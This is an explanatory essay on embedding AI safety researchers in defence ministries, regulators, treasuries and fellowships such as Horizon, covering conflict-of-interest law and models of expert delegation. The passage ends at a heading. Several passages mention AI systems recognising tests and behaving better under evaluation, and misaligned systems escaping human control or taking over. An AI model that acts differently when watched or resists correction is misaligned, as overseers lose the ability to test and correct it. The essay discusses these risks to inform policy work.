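# Placing AI Safety Researchers in Government, Regulators and Universities

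## Why place safety researchers inside other institutions?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. Much of the field works on misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers build a modern AI model by adjusting the vast set of numbers inside it until its outputs look right, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. A model can learn to produce such outputs without taking on the aim behind them, according to *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Many people in the field worry most about loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

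Most AI safety researchers work in AI companies, specialised non-profits and a few university groups. Some instead take a job at an institution outside the AI safety community, such as a defence ministry, a financial regulator or an economics department, where AI safety is at most a side concern, and try to bring the field's knowledge and concerns into the work done there. This is called embedding, and the institution they join is the host institution.

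AI safety institutes have been the most welcoming hosts so far. These are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. The British one, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before companies release them and brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries. Australia has its own institute, and the AI Security Institute reported that an international network for AI measurement and evaluation met in Seoul in July 2026. Safety researchers fit in easily at these institutes because the institutes exist to work on AI risk. Treasuries and central banks have other purposes, and the case for placing researchers there anyway starts from the small size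 of the safety field.

### A small field and where it looks

In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated that about 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe that would end or permanently cripple humanity. The latest detailed count, from September 2025, gives about 1,100, made up of some 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. It adds up the estimated full-time staff at every AI safety organisation that a search turned up. This method misses academics who do relevant work under another label, and it probably overcounts staff at broad institutes where only some of them think about catastrophe. The count also includes employees of the UK institute and the European Union's AI Office, so part of the field was already inside government.

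Newer estimates are less precise. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) says that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, a wider category. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight; Mentat gives Olson's count as about 373 people at four laboratories, or 3.4 per cent of the workforce. These figures are all consistent with a total between one thousand and a few thousand.

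AI safety researchers are spread unevenly across problems. According to 80,000 Hours, about 1,000 researchers work on alignment and control, while only tens work directly on the danger that someone uses AI to concentrate power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that discussion of AI risk centres on deliberate misuse and on abrupt action by misaligned systems. Critics outside the field object to this imbalance. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused research, and complains that the fixation on superintelligence makes questions such as democratic governance a lower priority. None of this proves that the neglected futures are more likely.

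### The coverage argument

Why would a community that cares about catastrophe in general bunch up in this way? One answer comes from how its members choose what to work on. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from an Oxford research group, separates two quantities that people tend to run together:

expected value of work on a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage within it

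Leverage here means how much good a strategy would do if the scenario came about. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by the end of 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once could plausibly achieve that larger reduction, so it does not tell them to abandon the early scenario. It adds that a large enough difference in likelihood could outweigh the difference in leverage.

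The coverage argument extends this reasoning from dates to institutions. Members of a small community look for problems that their own work might solve, such as a technical flaw in models that a handful of companies build. A few dozen good researchers could find the remedy, and the companies could apply it. But a researcher at a safety non-profit has almost no influence over harm that runs through a military general staff, a treasury or a banking supervisor, so the community gives these futures low priority however probable they are. The staff of those institutions know war, tax or banking, but few of them know frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), so they do not see the problem coming. The result is a coverage gap, which is a plausible harmful future that few people are working on, or that the institution with power over it does not understand.

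How much good a safety researcher can do depends partly on where they work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sudden AI takeover has a probability of 10 per cent and a researcher outside government could do 2 units of good if it happened, for an expected gain of 0.2. A fiscal crisis caused by automation has a probability of 40 per cent, but the same researcher knows nobody in the treasury and could do only 0.1 units of good, for an expected gain of 0.04. Working on takeover risk is then the sensible choice. If the researcher worked inside the treasury, they might do 1 unit of good in a fiscal crisis, raising the expected gain there to 0.4, twice that of working on takeover risk from outside.

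The whole argument depends on that jump from 0.1 to 1, which nobody has measured. Treasuries may be hard to influence even from the inside, in which case the low score was right. The claim that powerful bodies lack knowledge of frontier AI also needs checking for each host institution.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the AI transition could go wrong, warns that a measure against one scenario can worsen another. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties may keep them from terrorists, but it also puts more power in a few hands. A specialist in one danger can easily miss such tradeoffs, which is another reason to want researchers who consider several scenarios.

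### Four gaps

A military that lets AI systems decide faster than officers can follow gains an edge over one that waits for human approval, and 80,000 Hours concludes that keeping people in the loop would eventually be suicidal. If both sides believe this, a misread signal could start an exchange of strikes before any commander has looked at it. A state might also threaten to strike first because it fears that an opponent's lead in AI will become permanent. Military deployment also changes the threat from misalignment. The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* contrasts a misaligned system on a lone server with one deployed throughout a major military. Defence ministries, their procurement offices and the commands that write the rules of use have authority over military AI. A safety researcher would bring them knowledge of how frontier models fail, in particular that a model may recognise a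 test and behave better in it than in the field.

Defence engineers, though, already have experience with safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that military systems must already comply with assurance frameworks tied to established risk thresholds. It accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", or replacing these methods with vague alternatives that speed up adoption and lower safety standards. On this view, a well-meaning newcomer from the AI world could do damage. Researchers are more useful in a narrower role, where they supply facts about model failure to the people who run the existing frameworks and leave the thresholds where they are or raise them.

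AI can harm labour markets and public finances without malfunctioning, so a company cannot solve this problem by making its model better behaved. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have taken about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI can do those other tasks as well, workers will no longer receive most of the income, and household spending and income tax revenue will fall. The tax system may speed up this change, because employers pay social contributions on human workers but nothing comparable on AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread AI use to people being unable to afford basic needs, and concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream, in how society absorbs the technology.

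Finance ministries, tax authorities and the agencies that pay unemployment benefit can act on the risk that AI displaces workers. Their economists understand revenue far better than any safety researcher. But they may lack a well-informed view of which tasks AI systems can already do and how fast that list is growing, and the nerve to run a forecast in which displaced workers find no new tasks to move to.

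In regulated sectors such as finance, the pressure to adopt AI comes from competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which one firm's AI trading systems outperform human traders and rivals have to follow. Later, a company's share price drops after its board overrules its AI advisers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* says AI could make civilisation more fragile in several ways, including through cascading failures of interconnected infrastructure. Central banks and financial regulators can inspect firms, require larger reserves and order them to stop a practice. The UK institute studies how to make critical sectors resilient, but it does not supervise banks. A safety researcher at the regulator could ask whether ten banks with apparently separate systems rely on the same two frontier models, so that a single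 flaw would affect them all at once.

The last gap is the hardest to assign to anyone. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over society that could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, purchases and strikes, and partly because these systems have always needed people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to keep them reasonably content, and a company has to sell to people with wages. If AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

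People might stay rich, at least for a while, even as they lose power. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, output grows and people receive welfare payments, but they decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure food, land or energy against AI-run competitors. Society also can't count on one system to fix problems in another. If the state hands out the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. A treasury official who designs a generous redistribution scheme could therefore solve the economic problem while worsening the political one, and would have little reason to notice.

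Authority over all this is split among legislatures, tax authorities, competition regulators and electoral bodies. The most concrete openings for safety researchers are in measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether humans can still follow it. A national statistics office could collect these figures, and a safety researcher there could identify which ones would give early warning. Developing the underlying theory requires economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, which is one argument for placing safety researchers in university departments.

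The hypothesis is far from settled. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely it is and lists the main doubts: AI systems that do what people want might help people keep their influence, the loss might fall well short of catastrophe, or there might be nothing useful to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption in such accounts that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. An embedded researcher with this worry would spend the first years finding out whether the problem is real.

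### Three ways to fill a gap

A safety researcher can work on one of these gaps without changing jobs. Working from outside takes few resources and leaves the researcher free to publish and criticise. Outside researchers named gradual disempowerment and drew up the first list of indicators for it. But outsiders do not see draft rules or confidential data, and officials do not have to read their papers.

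There is also a strong case for persuading experts who already work at these institutions. An economist with twenty years at a central bank knows which committee matters and has the standing to raise an unusual subject there. If that economist takes up AI risk, the bank doesn't have to hire someone who must first learn how it works. But the economist's knowledge of AI is hard to keep current. Frontier models change within months, and an official who read a convincing briefing last year may have no one to ask when the next system behaves differently. The expert also needs time for work outside the job description.

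Placing a researcher inside an institution solves the upkeep problem, because the researcher is there when a question comes up. It can also give the researcher access that outsiders don't have. The UK's AISI, for example, gets to use leading models before their release. *Why I joined AISI*, by Geoffrey Irving, is the best-known account of such a move. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute in April 2024. Irving thought that technical safety was progressing too slowly, that governments needed to know this, and that technical work close to policy was "even more understaffed" than the rest of the field, especially among senior people. All but one of the people Irving consulted agreed with the choice.

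That testimony deserves some discount, since the essay ends by inviting applications. Irving also argues only that more technical safety researchers should work close to policy, and says it would be bad if all of them did. The institute was built for people like him, so it is unclear whether its record, which later sections examine, would carry over to a defence ministry with its own hierarchy and vocabulary.

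A placement beats the two alternatives only if three conditions hold. First, the post must have influence, meaning that some decision could come out differently because of the person in it. A researcher whose memos go to a unit that nobody consults doesn't have that influence. Second, the person must keep the aims they came with through years of promotions, colleagues and deadlines that reward other things. Some people lose those aims, and the host institution may change them more than they change it. Third, there must have been no equally good candidate, because the placement's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had someone else held the post. If the runner-up knew frontier AI just as well and cared about the same dangers, the placement achieved almost nothing, however important the job, and the safety field lost a researcher.

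These conditions multiply, so the case fails if any one of them is not met. They also conflict. An influential post attracts strong applicants, so hiring any one of them makes less difference. An obscure post in an agency that has never thought about AI may have no other qualified applicant, but it may also have no influence. The best openings are probably posts whose importance other people have not yet noticed, and these are hard to recognise in advance.

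## How do they get in, and who pays them?

Ordinary government recruitment is slow, and public salaries for technical specialists are far below what AI companies pay. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Law School study of federal staffing, reports that officials in the Biden White House called workforce problems "one of the biggest barriers" to carrying out the president's 2023 executive order on AI. Governments have opened other routes into these jobs, and the American ones are the best documented. The terms of these routes matter because a funder may expect something in return for paying a researcher, and anyone who can end the post has power over the researcher.

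### Direct hiring

In the simplest arrangement, the host institution hires and pays the researcher, and can dismiss them under its normal employment rules. Irving's post at the UK institute works this way. In December 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service, announced a recruitment scheme called the US Tech Force. Euronews (2025) reported that it would start with about 1,000 technologists in spring 2026, each serving one to two years. Its stated purposes are to modernise government and to help win a race for AI dominance, so a safety researcher who joined would have to introduce the safety agenda themselves. Experienced employees of participating companies can also take leave to train and mentor the recruits, and many of these employees will presumably return to their companies afterwards.

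A criminal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, bars executive branch employees from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" in which they, or an organisation that employs them, have a financial interest. A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small identifiable class of them. Awarding a contract to one AI company counts, while drafting a broad national strategy usually doesn't. Sections 203 and 205 limit when officials can represent outside parties before the government.

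Section 208 does not cover congressional staff, for whom the House and Senate write their own ethics rules. Congress hires few AI specialists directly. In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran advertised for an AI fellow, apparently the first time a House member had recruited personal staff to work only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is*). Moran said that in other offices, AI is one of several subjects a staff member covers.

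### Loans from universities and non-profits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a university, a state or local government, or an eligible non-profit. Congress meant it mainly to send federal expertise to the states, but within about five years agencies were using it to fill gaps in their own staff. By 2022, borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation. Under President Biden, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the National AI Director both served on such loans. Rob Reich came to the US government's AI testing centre on loan from Stanford.

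The agency, the lender and the researcher sign a written agreement that sets out duties and pay. They negotiate how to split the cost, and the lender may cover the whole salary. The researcher can keep an outside salary well above the government scale. A loan lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more. Either the agency or the lender can end it early, with 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons where possible. OPM can also order an agency to end a loan that breaks the rules.

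A non-profit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, applicants must submit their articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of non-profit status. Since 1997 each agency has decided which organisations qualify, and agencies no longer send OPM copies of their agreements. Oversight had declined long before 1997. Cui and colleagues found that by 1989 OPM had two full-time positions for supervising the whole programme.

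Borrowed staff must obey federal ethics law, and section 208 is awkward for them because they have two employers. From 2011 to 2014 the deputy director of an industry non-profit was on loan to the US housing department, in charge of the division that developed rules for the bodies the non-profit represented. The department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest". However, an exemption lets university staff on full leave from their institution work on generally applicable rules that affect it. Part-timers don't get the exemption, and neither does anyone on loan from a non-profit.

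These rules have limited reach in AI safety. A safety non-profit that hoped to win a testing contract from the agency would create a conflict much like the one at the housing department, but one that only wanted stricter rules for AI companies would not, because a policy aim is not a financial interest. The statute also covers the interests of the researcher's employer, but the wording that Cui and colleagues quote does not extend it to that employer's donors, who are the subject of most of the public argument about AI fellows.

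### Programme managers and part-time advisers

A programme manager at a research agency such as DARPA, which funds speculative research for the US military, picks a technical problem and funds teams that might solve it. The agency pays the manager either directly or by reimbursing a university under the 1970 Act. The post usually lasts three to five years, but the agency can end it sooner. The budget is what attracts safety researchers, because a manager can fund work on a neglected problem without persuading a minister that it matters.

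The conflict rules restrict these managers most because they control a budget. In the 1990s a manager on loan to a Pentagon office directed $40.8 million of procurement, including about $11 million for the manager's home institution, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The office asked for a waiver only after the manager had started work, and the inspector general objected that the waiver should have come first. NASA limits the risk by restricting borrowed staff's service on the committees that select missions. AI safety is a small field in which most qualified grant applicants know each other, so managers drawn from it would often need to recuse themselves from funding decisions.

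Part-time advisers keep their main job. In the US, many serve as "special government employees", who work no more than 130 days a year. The agency may or may not pay them for those days, and it can dismiss them at any time. Sections 203 and 205 apply to them less strictly, but section 208 still applies, and the federal ethics office has warned that it comes up often because they usually have substantial outside employment.

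International bodies have their own rules and similar problems with conflicts of interest. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a UN expert panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel had assessed.

### The Horizon fellowship

In an externally funded fellowship, a non-profit selects and pays the fellow, while a government office or think tank directs the fellow's work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the largest such scheme for AI in Washington and began placing fellows in 2022. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, according to its job advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

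Horizon pays junior fellows $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits, according to the call for its 2027 cohort in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows serve six months and can go only to think tanks. The others serve twelve months, with a possible second term, in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Because some fellows go to think tanks, Horizon's total placements exceed the number of people it places in government.

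Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Those selected train part-time from January to March in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. Fellows then choose which offices to approach as possible hosts, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a place. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments, DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

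In July 2026 Horizon added a faster scheme for people with relevant experience. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Both groups go straight into executive branch offices to work on AI security, and several of those offices require a security clearance. These salaries remove much of the financial penalty for leaving industry, at least for people who don't hold shares in a successful AI company.

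The money comes from philanthropy. Horizon accepts no government or corporate funding, according to the fundraising site fundsforNGOs. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, or 39 per cent of the recorded total, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds recommend where their money should go, but the public filings name only the manager. The original donors of at least 46 per cent of the total are therefore not identified.

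### The Politico investigation

Outside funding for government jobs was already controversial when Horizon's first fellows arrived. In December 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of posts in the Biden administration, and in January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of staff loans under the 1970 Act. In October 2023 Politico reported on AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is Moskovitz and Tuna's grant-making organisation. Many of these fellows had come through Horizon.

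Politico found more than a dozen such fellows working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators for AI legislation, and each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security Departments. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would constrain technology companies.

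Tim Stretton, director of congressional oversight work at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the laws governing that industry, and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon answered that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. It also said that host organisations drive the fellows' work entirely. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports both positions.

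Stretton oversimplifies who the funder is. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* notes, but it is a charitable funder that has also spent heavily on the dangers of AI. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good and in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Blumenthal sat on a committee where plans for licensing AI had just appeared. Licensing would constrain AI companies, but it could also protect the largest of them, which can handle the paperwork more easily than newcomers can. A funder with ties to those companies might therefore support the same policy out of fear of AI or out of self-interest.

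The financial part of the worry has grown since 2023. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Such a funder has more to give when AI companies prosper. It may still back rules that cost them money, but it can no longer answer critics by saying it is a charity.

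### What a funder can control

Most of a funder's influence over a fellow comes before the placement starts. Donors choose to fund a fellowship in AI and biotechnology rather than, say, housing or pensions, and they decide how many fellows it can afford and what it pays. Horizon then picks the fellows, trains them and introduces them to its contacts. This influence doesn't require an ideological test, because a programme with roots in effective altruism will attract applicants who worry about AI catastrophe, and they will bring that worry to their placements without being told to.

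The funder has little control over fellows once their placements begin. The host assigns the work, reads the memos and can end the placement. A fellow who kept pushing a donor's cause against a senator's wishes would soon be given no work. Horizon could decline to pay for a second term, but a fellow who has impressed the host may have a permanent job by then. Someone planning a career in AI policy still has a reason to stay on good terms with the fellowship's donors, because think tanks that hire former fellows often get money from the same donors.

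Export controls are the best available test, because many effective altruists favour limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to the Washington Examiner, one fellow worked in support of such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow wrote it, Banks might have introduced one anyway, since national security hawks had wanted such controls for their own reasons and he may have taken on a technology fellow because he already meant to legislate. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and about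 effective altruism, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. The placements don't suggest a partisan operation either, with nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Horizon's defence is awkward for the strategy of embedding. If fellows do only what their hosts want, a donor who fears AI catastrophe is paying for general technical literacy in Congress, which is useful but closes a coverage gap only when the host cares about that gap. If fellows do shift attention towards catastrophic risk, the donor gets the benefit described in the coverage argument, but the critics are right that private money is helping to set a public agenda. That influence isn't necessarily improper. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures, more than twice what Horizon received in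 three years. But unlike lobbyists, who openly represent one side, fellows attend meetings as staff.

Better disclosure would deal with part of this. An office could publish each fellow's name, salary, previous employer and shareholdings, along with who pays the salary and which donors the money originally came from. Anyone could then see whether a fellow who had just left OpenAI still owned a stake in it, which is a far more concrete conflict than a belief about the future. Horizon already publishes its fellows' names, so Lazzaro's word "covertly" describes the donor-advised money better than the people. Current law requires less disclosure than this. Borrowed staff with ad hoc duties do not have to file a public financial report. Journalists can use the Freedom of Information Act to request the agreements under which agencies borrow staff, but the Act does not apply to Congress.

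Disclosure would not show whether a fellow changed a bill, or whether another aide would have given the same advice. Answering those questions takes drafts, memos and candid testimony from the host.

### Counting careers

Horizon reports that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Its 2025 call, which the job site Rise reposted, gave much the same figure. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, reports that 100 per cent of the fellows who had finished by the time of writing stayed in policy and public service.

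Retention in policy jobs does not measure influence on policy. A former fellow with no influence counts the same as one who rewrote a safety rule, and a job at a think tank counts the same as one in the Pentagon. The figure also doesn't show that the fellowship caused the career, since most applicants already want to work in policy and some would have got there anyway. It does show that hosts and similar employers find these people worth hiring, which is some evidence of competence.

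Older programmes are a natural comparison for Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and later to federal agencies too, while TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Retention rates would be a poor way to rank these programmes against Horizon, because a chemist who spends a year in the Senate and returns to the laboratory knowing how a bill passes has met AAAS's aims, but Horizon would count that chemist as a loss. Scientific societies sponsor many of the AAAS fellows in Congress, and agencies pay for many of those in the executive branch, so the AAAS fellowships do not depend on a single donor with views on one technology. Horizon has also funded both organisations. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation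 and $150,000 to AAAS.

A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly won a Horizon fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, since the finalists have similar skills and ambitions. An evaluator could follow both groups for five years and ask their employers which decisions each person had affected. If both groups ended up in comparable jobs with comparable influence, the fellowship would have added little beyond a quicker start.

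## How can one insider change what an institution decides?

A safety researcher in a mid-level post can make the most difference before a decision reaches the minister or agency head who signs it. By that point, other people have usually settled which problem the decision addresses, what the options are and which figures count. How much difference the researcher can make depends on their discretion, which is an official's freedom to decide a matter without approval from above. Superiors grant discretion, and they have reasons to withhold it from someone who joins to advance a cause.

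### Where an insider can intervene

Suppose a safety researcher at a banking supervisor reads the banks' routine filings about software suppliers and finds that most lending systems run on the same two frontier models, the hidden dependence described earlier. Colleagues had the same filings but thought of suppliers as a purchasing matter. Because the researcher notices early, the supervisor can ask for changes before the banks have rebuilt their operations around these systems. But early warnings are easy to put off because no one has lost money yet, and a researcher whose first several warnings come to nothing will struggle to get later ones heard.

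If the supervisor decides to act, someone has to draft the guidance, which might tell banks to retest an AI system after any "material change". The drafter can define that phrase to cover only changes the bank makes, or to include a supplier's update to the underlying model, which the bank may not even notice. Reviewers with forty pages to read will often leave the definition unchanged. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), a political scientist's essay on how experts shape international policy, explains this kind of influence more generally. Organisations rarely compare every possible policy. They look until they find an acceptable one, which Herbert Simon called "satisficing", so experts who rule out some options early can limit what officials choose from. A drafter has much less freedom when a clause costs somebody money, because the banks' lawyers will read that clause closely.

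The supervisor also has to choose what to measure. The researcher could propose counting the banks that would have to stop lending if one supplier's AI model became unavailable. Banks could easily report how often their AI systems make mistakes on an ordinary day, but that figure wouldn't measure the effect of a shared model failing everywhere at once. Once the count appears in a quarterly report, managers have to explain any rise in it, even after the researcher has left. But banks may learn to lower the count without reducing the risk, for instance by signing a contract with a backup supplier whose system nobody has tried.

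Briefing a decision-maker is one of the quicker ways to influence a decision. A researcher who gets ten minutes with the head of supervision at a bank regulator before a decision can explain why a model that passed its tests may still behave differently in use. The effect can fade just as quickly, since the banks' own experts may brief the same person next.

An insider can have a more lasting influence through hiring. A researcher who helps write the job description and the technical test for new posts can leave the supervisor with three people who understand frontier models instead of one. Haas argues that expert groups make their influence last by gaining positions inside national administrations and international secretariats. But a unit that recruits only from the researcher's own circle will share that circle's blind spots and soon look like a faction.

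An insider can also connect groups of experts who don't normally meet. The banking supervisor's staff know which banks share a supplier, testers at an AI safety institute know how that supplier's model fails, and cyber-security officials know who is trying to break into it. A researcher with contacts in all three places can arrange a joint exercise, if confidentiality rules let the groups share what they know. The three groups don't have to agree about everything. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits a community of American experts with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control internationally, and describes it as several factions that had common ground against their rivals.

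### Why officials turn to experts

Haas argues that specialists gain influence when officials are uncertain. When a problem is new and technical, officials may not know which allies to call or even which outcome would serve their own agency, and familiar political tactics give them little guidance. They do not always recognise this by themselves, and it often takes a crisis to break their habits. They then ask specialists what caused the crisis, how it connects with other problems, who stands to gain or lose, and what policy would help. The specialists' answers shape what officials want as well as how they pursue it.

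The experts Haas has in mind form an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. They share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Interest groups have aims too, but they would stay in a debate even if findings undermined their beliefs about causes, while members of an epistemic community would withdraw. In disputes over whaling, whale scientists formed an epistemic community, but the environmental lobby and whaling industry managers did not.

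AI safety researchers only partly fit this definition. They share an aim and many values, but they disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and economists or defence engineers may not accept their standards of evidence. An official could reasonably see them as a lobby. An embedded researcher is more credible when making narrow claims that specialists outside the safety field can check, such as a demonstration that a particular model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

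Even a genuine epistemic community can have no effect. Politicians may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. Haas notes, however, that experts brought in this way sometimes steer the policy in a direction its sponsors did not intend. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts disagree, politics tends to decide the outcome. Earlier studies of science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that the concept of an epistemic community had changed little since 1992 and that most researchers had studied single cases, usually groups of scientists. Such cases can show how a group gained influence, but not how many similar groups failed.

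### When a superior hands over the decision

An official may need an expert's knowledge but not trust the expert to use it well. In a simple model, an agency head must decide how many weeks of testing an AI system needs before staff may use it. The right number, θ, depends on facts the head doesn't know. The head's best guess is the average, μ, around which θ has variance σ². The expert knows θ exactly but leans towards caution and would choose θ + b, where b is the expert's bias. The loss from an error is its square, so a two-week mistake is four times as bad as a one-week mistake.

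expected loss if the head decides alone = average of (μ − θ)² = σ²

loss if the expert decides = (θ + b − θ)² = b²

The head should therefore delegate only if b² is below σ². With σ² = 4, the head's guess is typically off by about two weeks. An expert who adds one week (b = 1) causes a loss of 1, compared with 4 if the head guesses, so the head does better to delegate. An expert who adds three weeks (b = 3) also knows the right answer but causes a loss of 9, so the head does better to guess.

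The head cannot observe b and must estimate it. If the true bias is 1 but the head believes it is 3, the head decides alone and has a loss of 4 instead of 1, and the researcher has no more authority than someone whose bias really was 3. Doubt alone can have this effect. If the head thinks the expert is equally likely to add zero or three weeks, the average bias is 1.5, whose square is 2.25, but the expected loss from delegating is (0 + 9) ÷ 2 = 4.5, which is more than the loss of 4 from deciding alone. Suspicion may come from a fellow's donors, a former employer or old blog posts, none of which proves that the researcher would decide badly. A later section examines a case of perceived bias, the removal of the safety researcher Collin Burns from the US government's AI testing centre.

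A researcher can reduce such suspicion by disclosing funding and past work at the start, and by recommending less testing when the evidence supports less. If a researcher asks for more caution every time, the head cannot tell whether their bias is 1 or 3.

The head could also ask the expert for advice and then decide. But if the head subtracts a week to correct for the expert's bias, an expert who expects this has a reason to add two weeks instead of one. The head can then neither take the advice at face value nor reliably correct it. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a superior does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) finds that advice can be the better choice when the superior is unsure how biased the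 expert is. A newly arrived safety researcher, whose motives colleagues cannot yet judge, should expect to advise for some time before anyone delegates a decision to them.

The model's least realistic assumption for AI is that the expert knows the right answer. Nobody knows how much testing would prevent a catastrophe. If the expert's knowledge cuts the variance only from 4 to 3.5, the expected loss from delegating is 3.5 + b², and the head should delegate only if b² is below 0.5. In general, the squared bias has to be smaller than the variance the expert removes. Officials who think AI forecasts are mostly guesswork will therefore reasonably tolerate very little bias from the forecasters. The model also leaves out accountability. A minister who delegates a decision still has to answer for it in public if it goes wrong.

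### Why agencies might want committed staff

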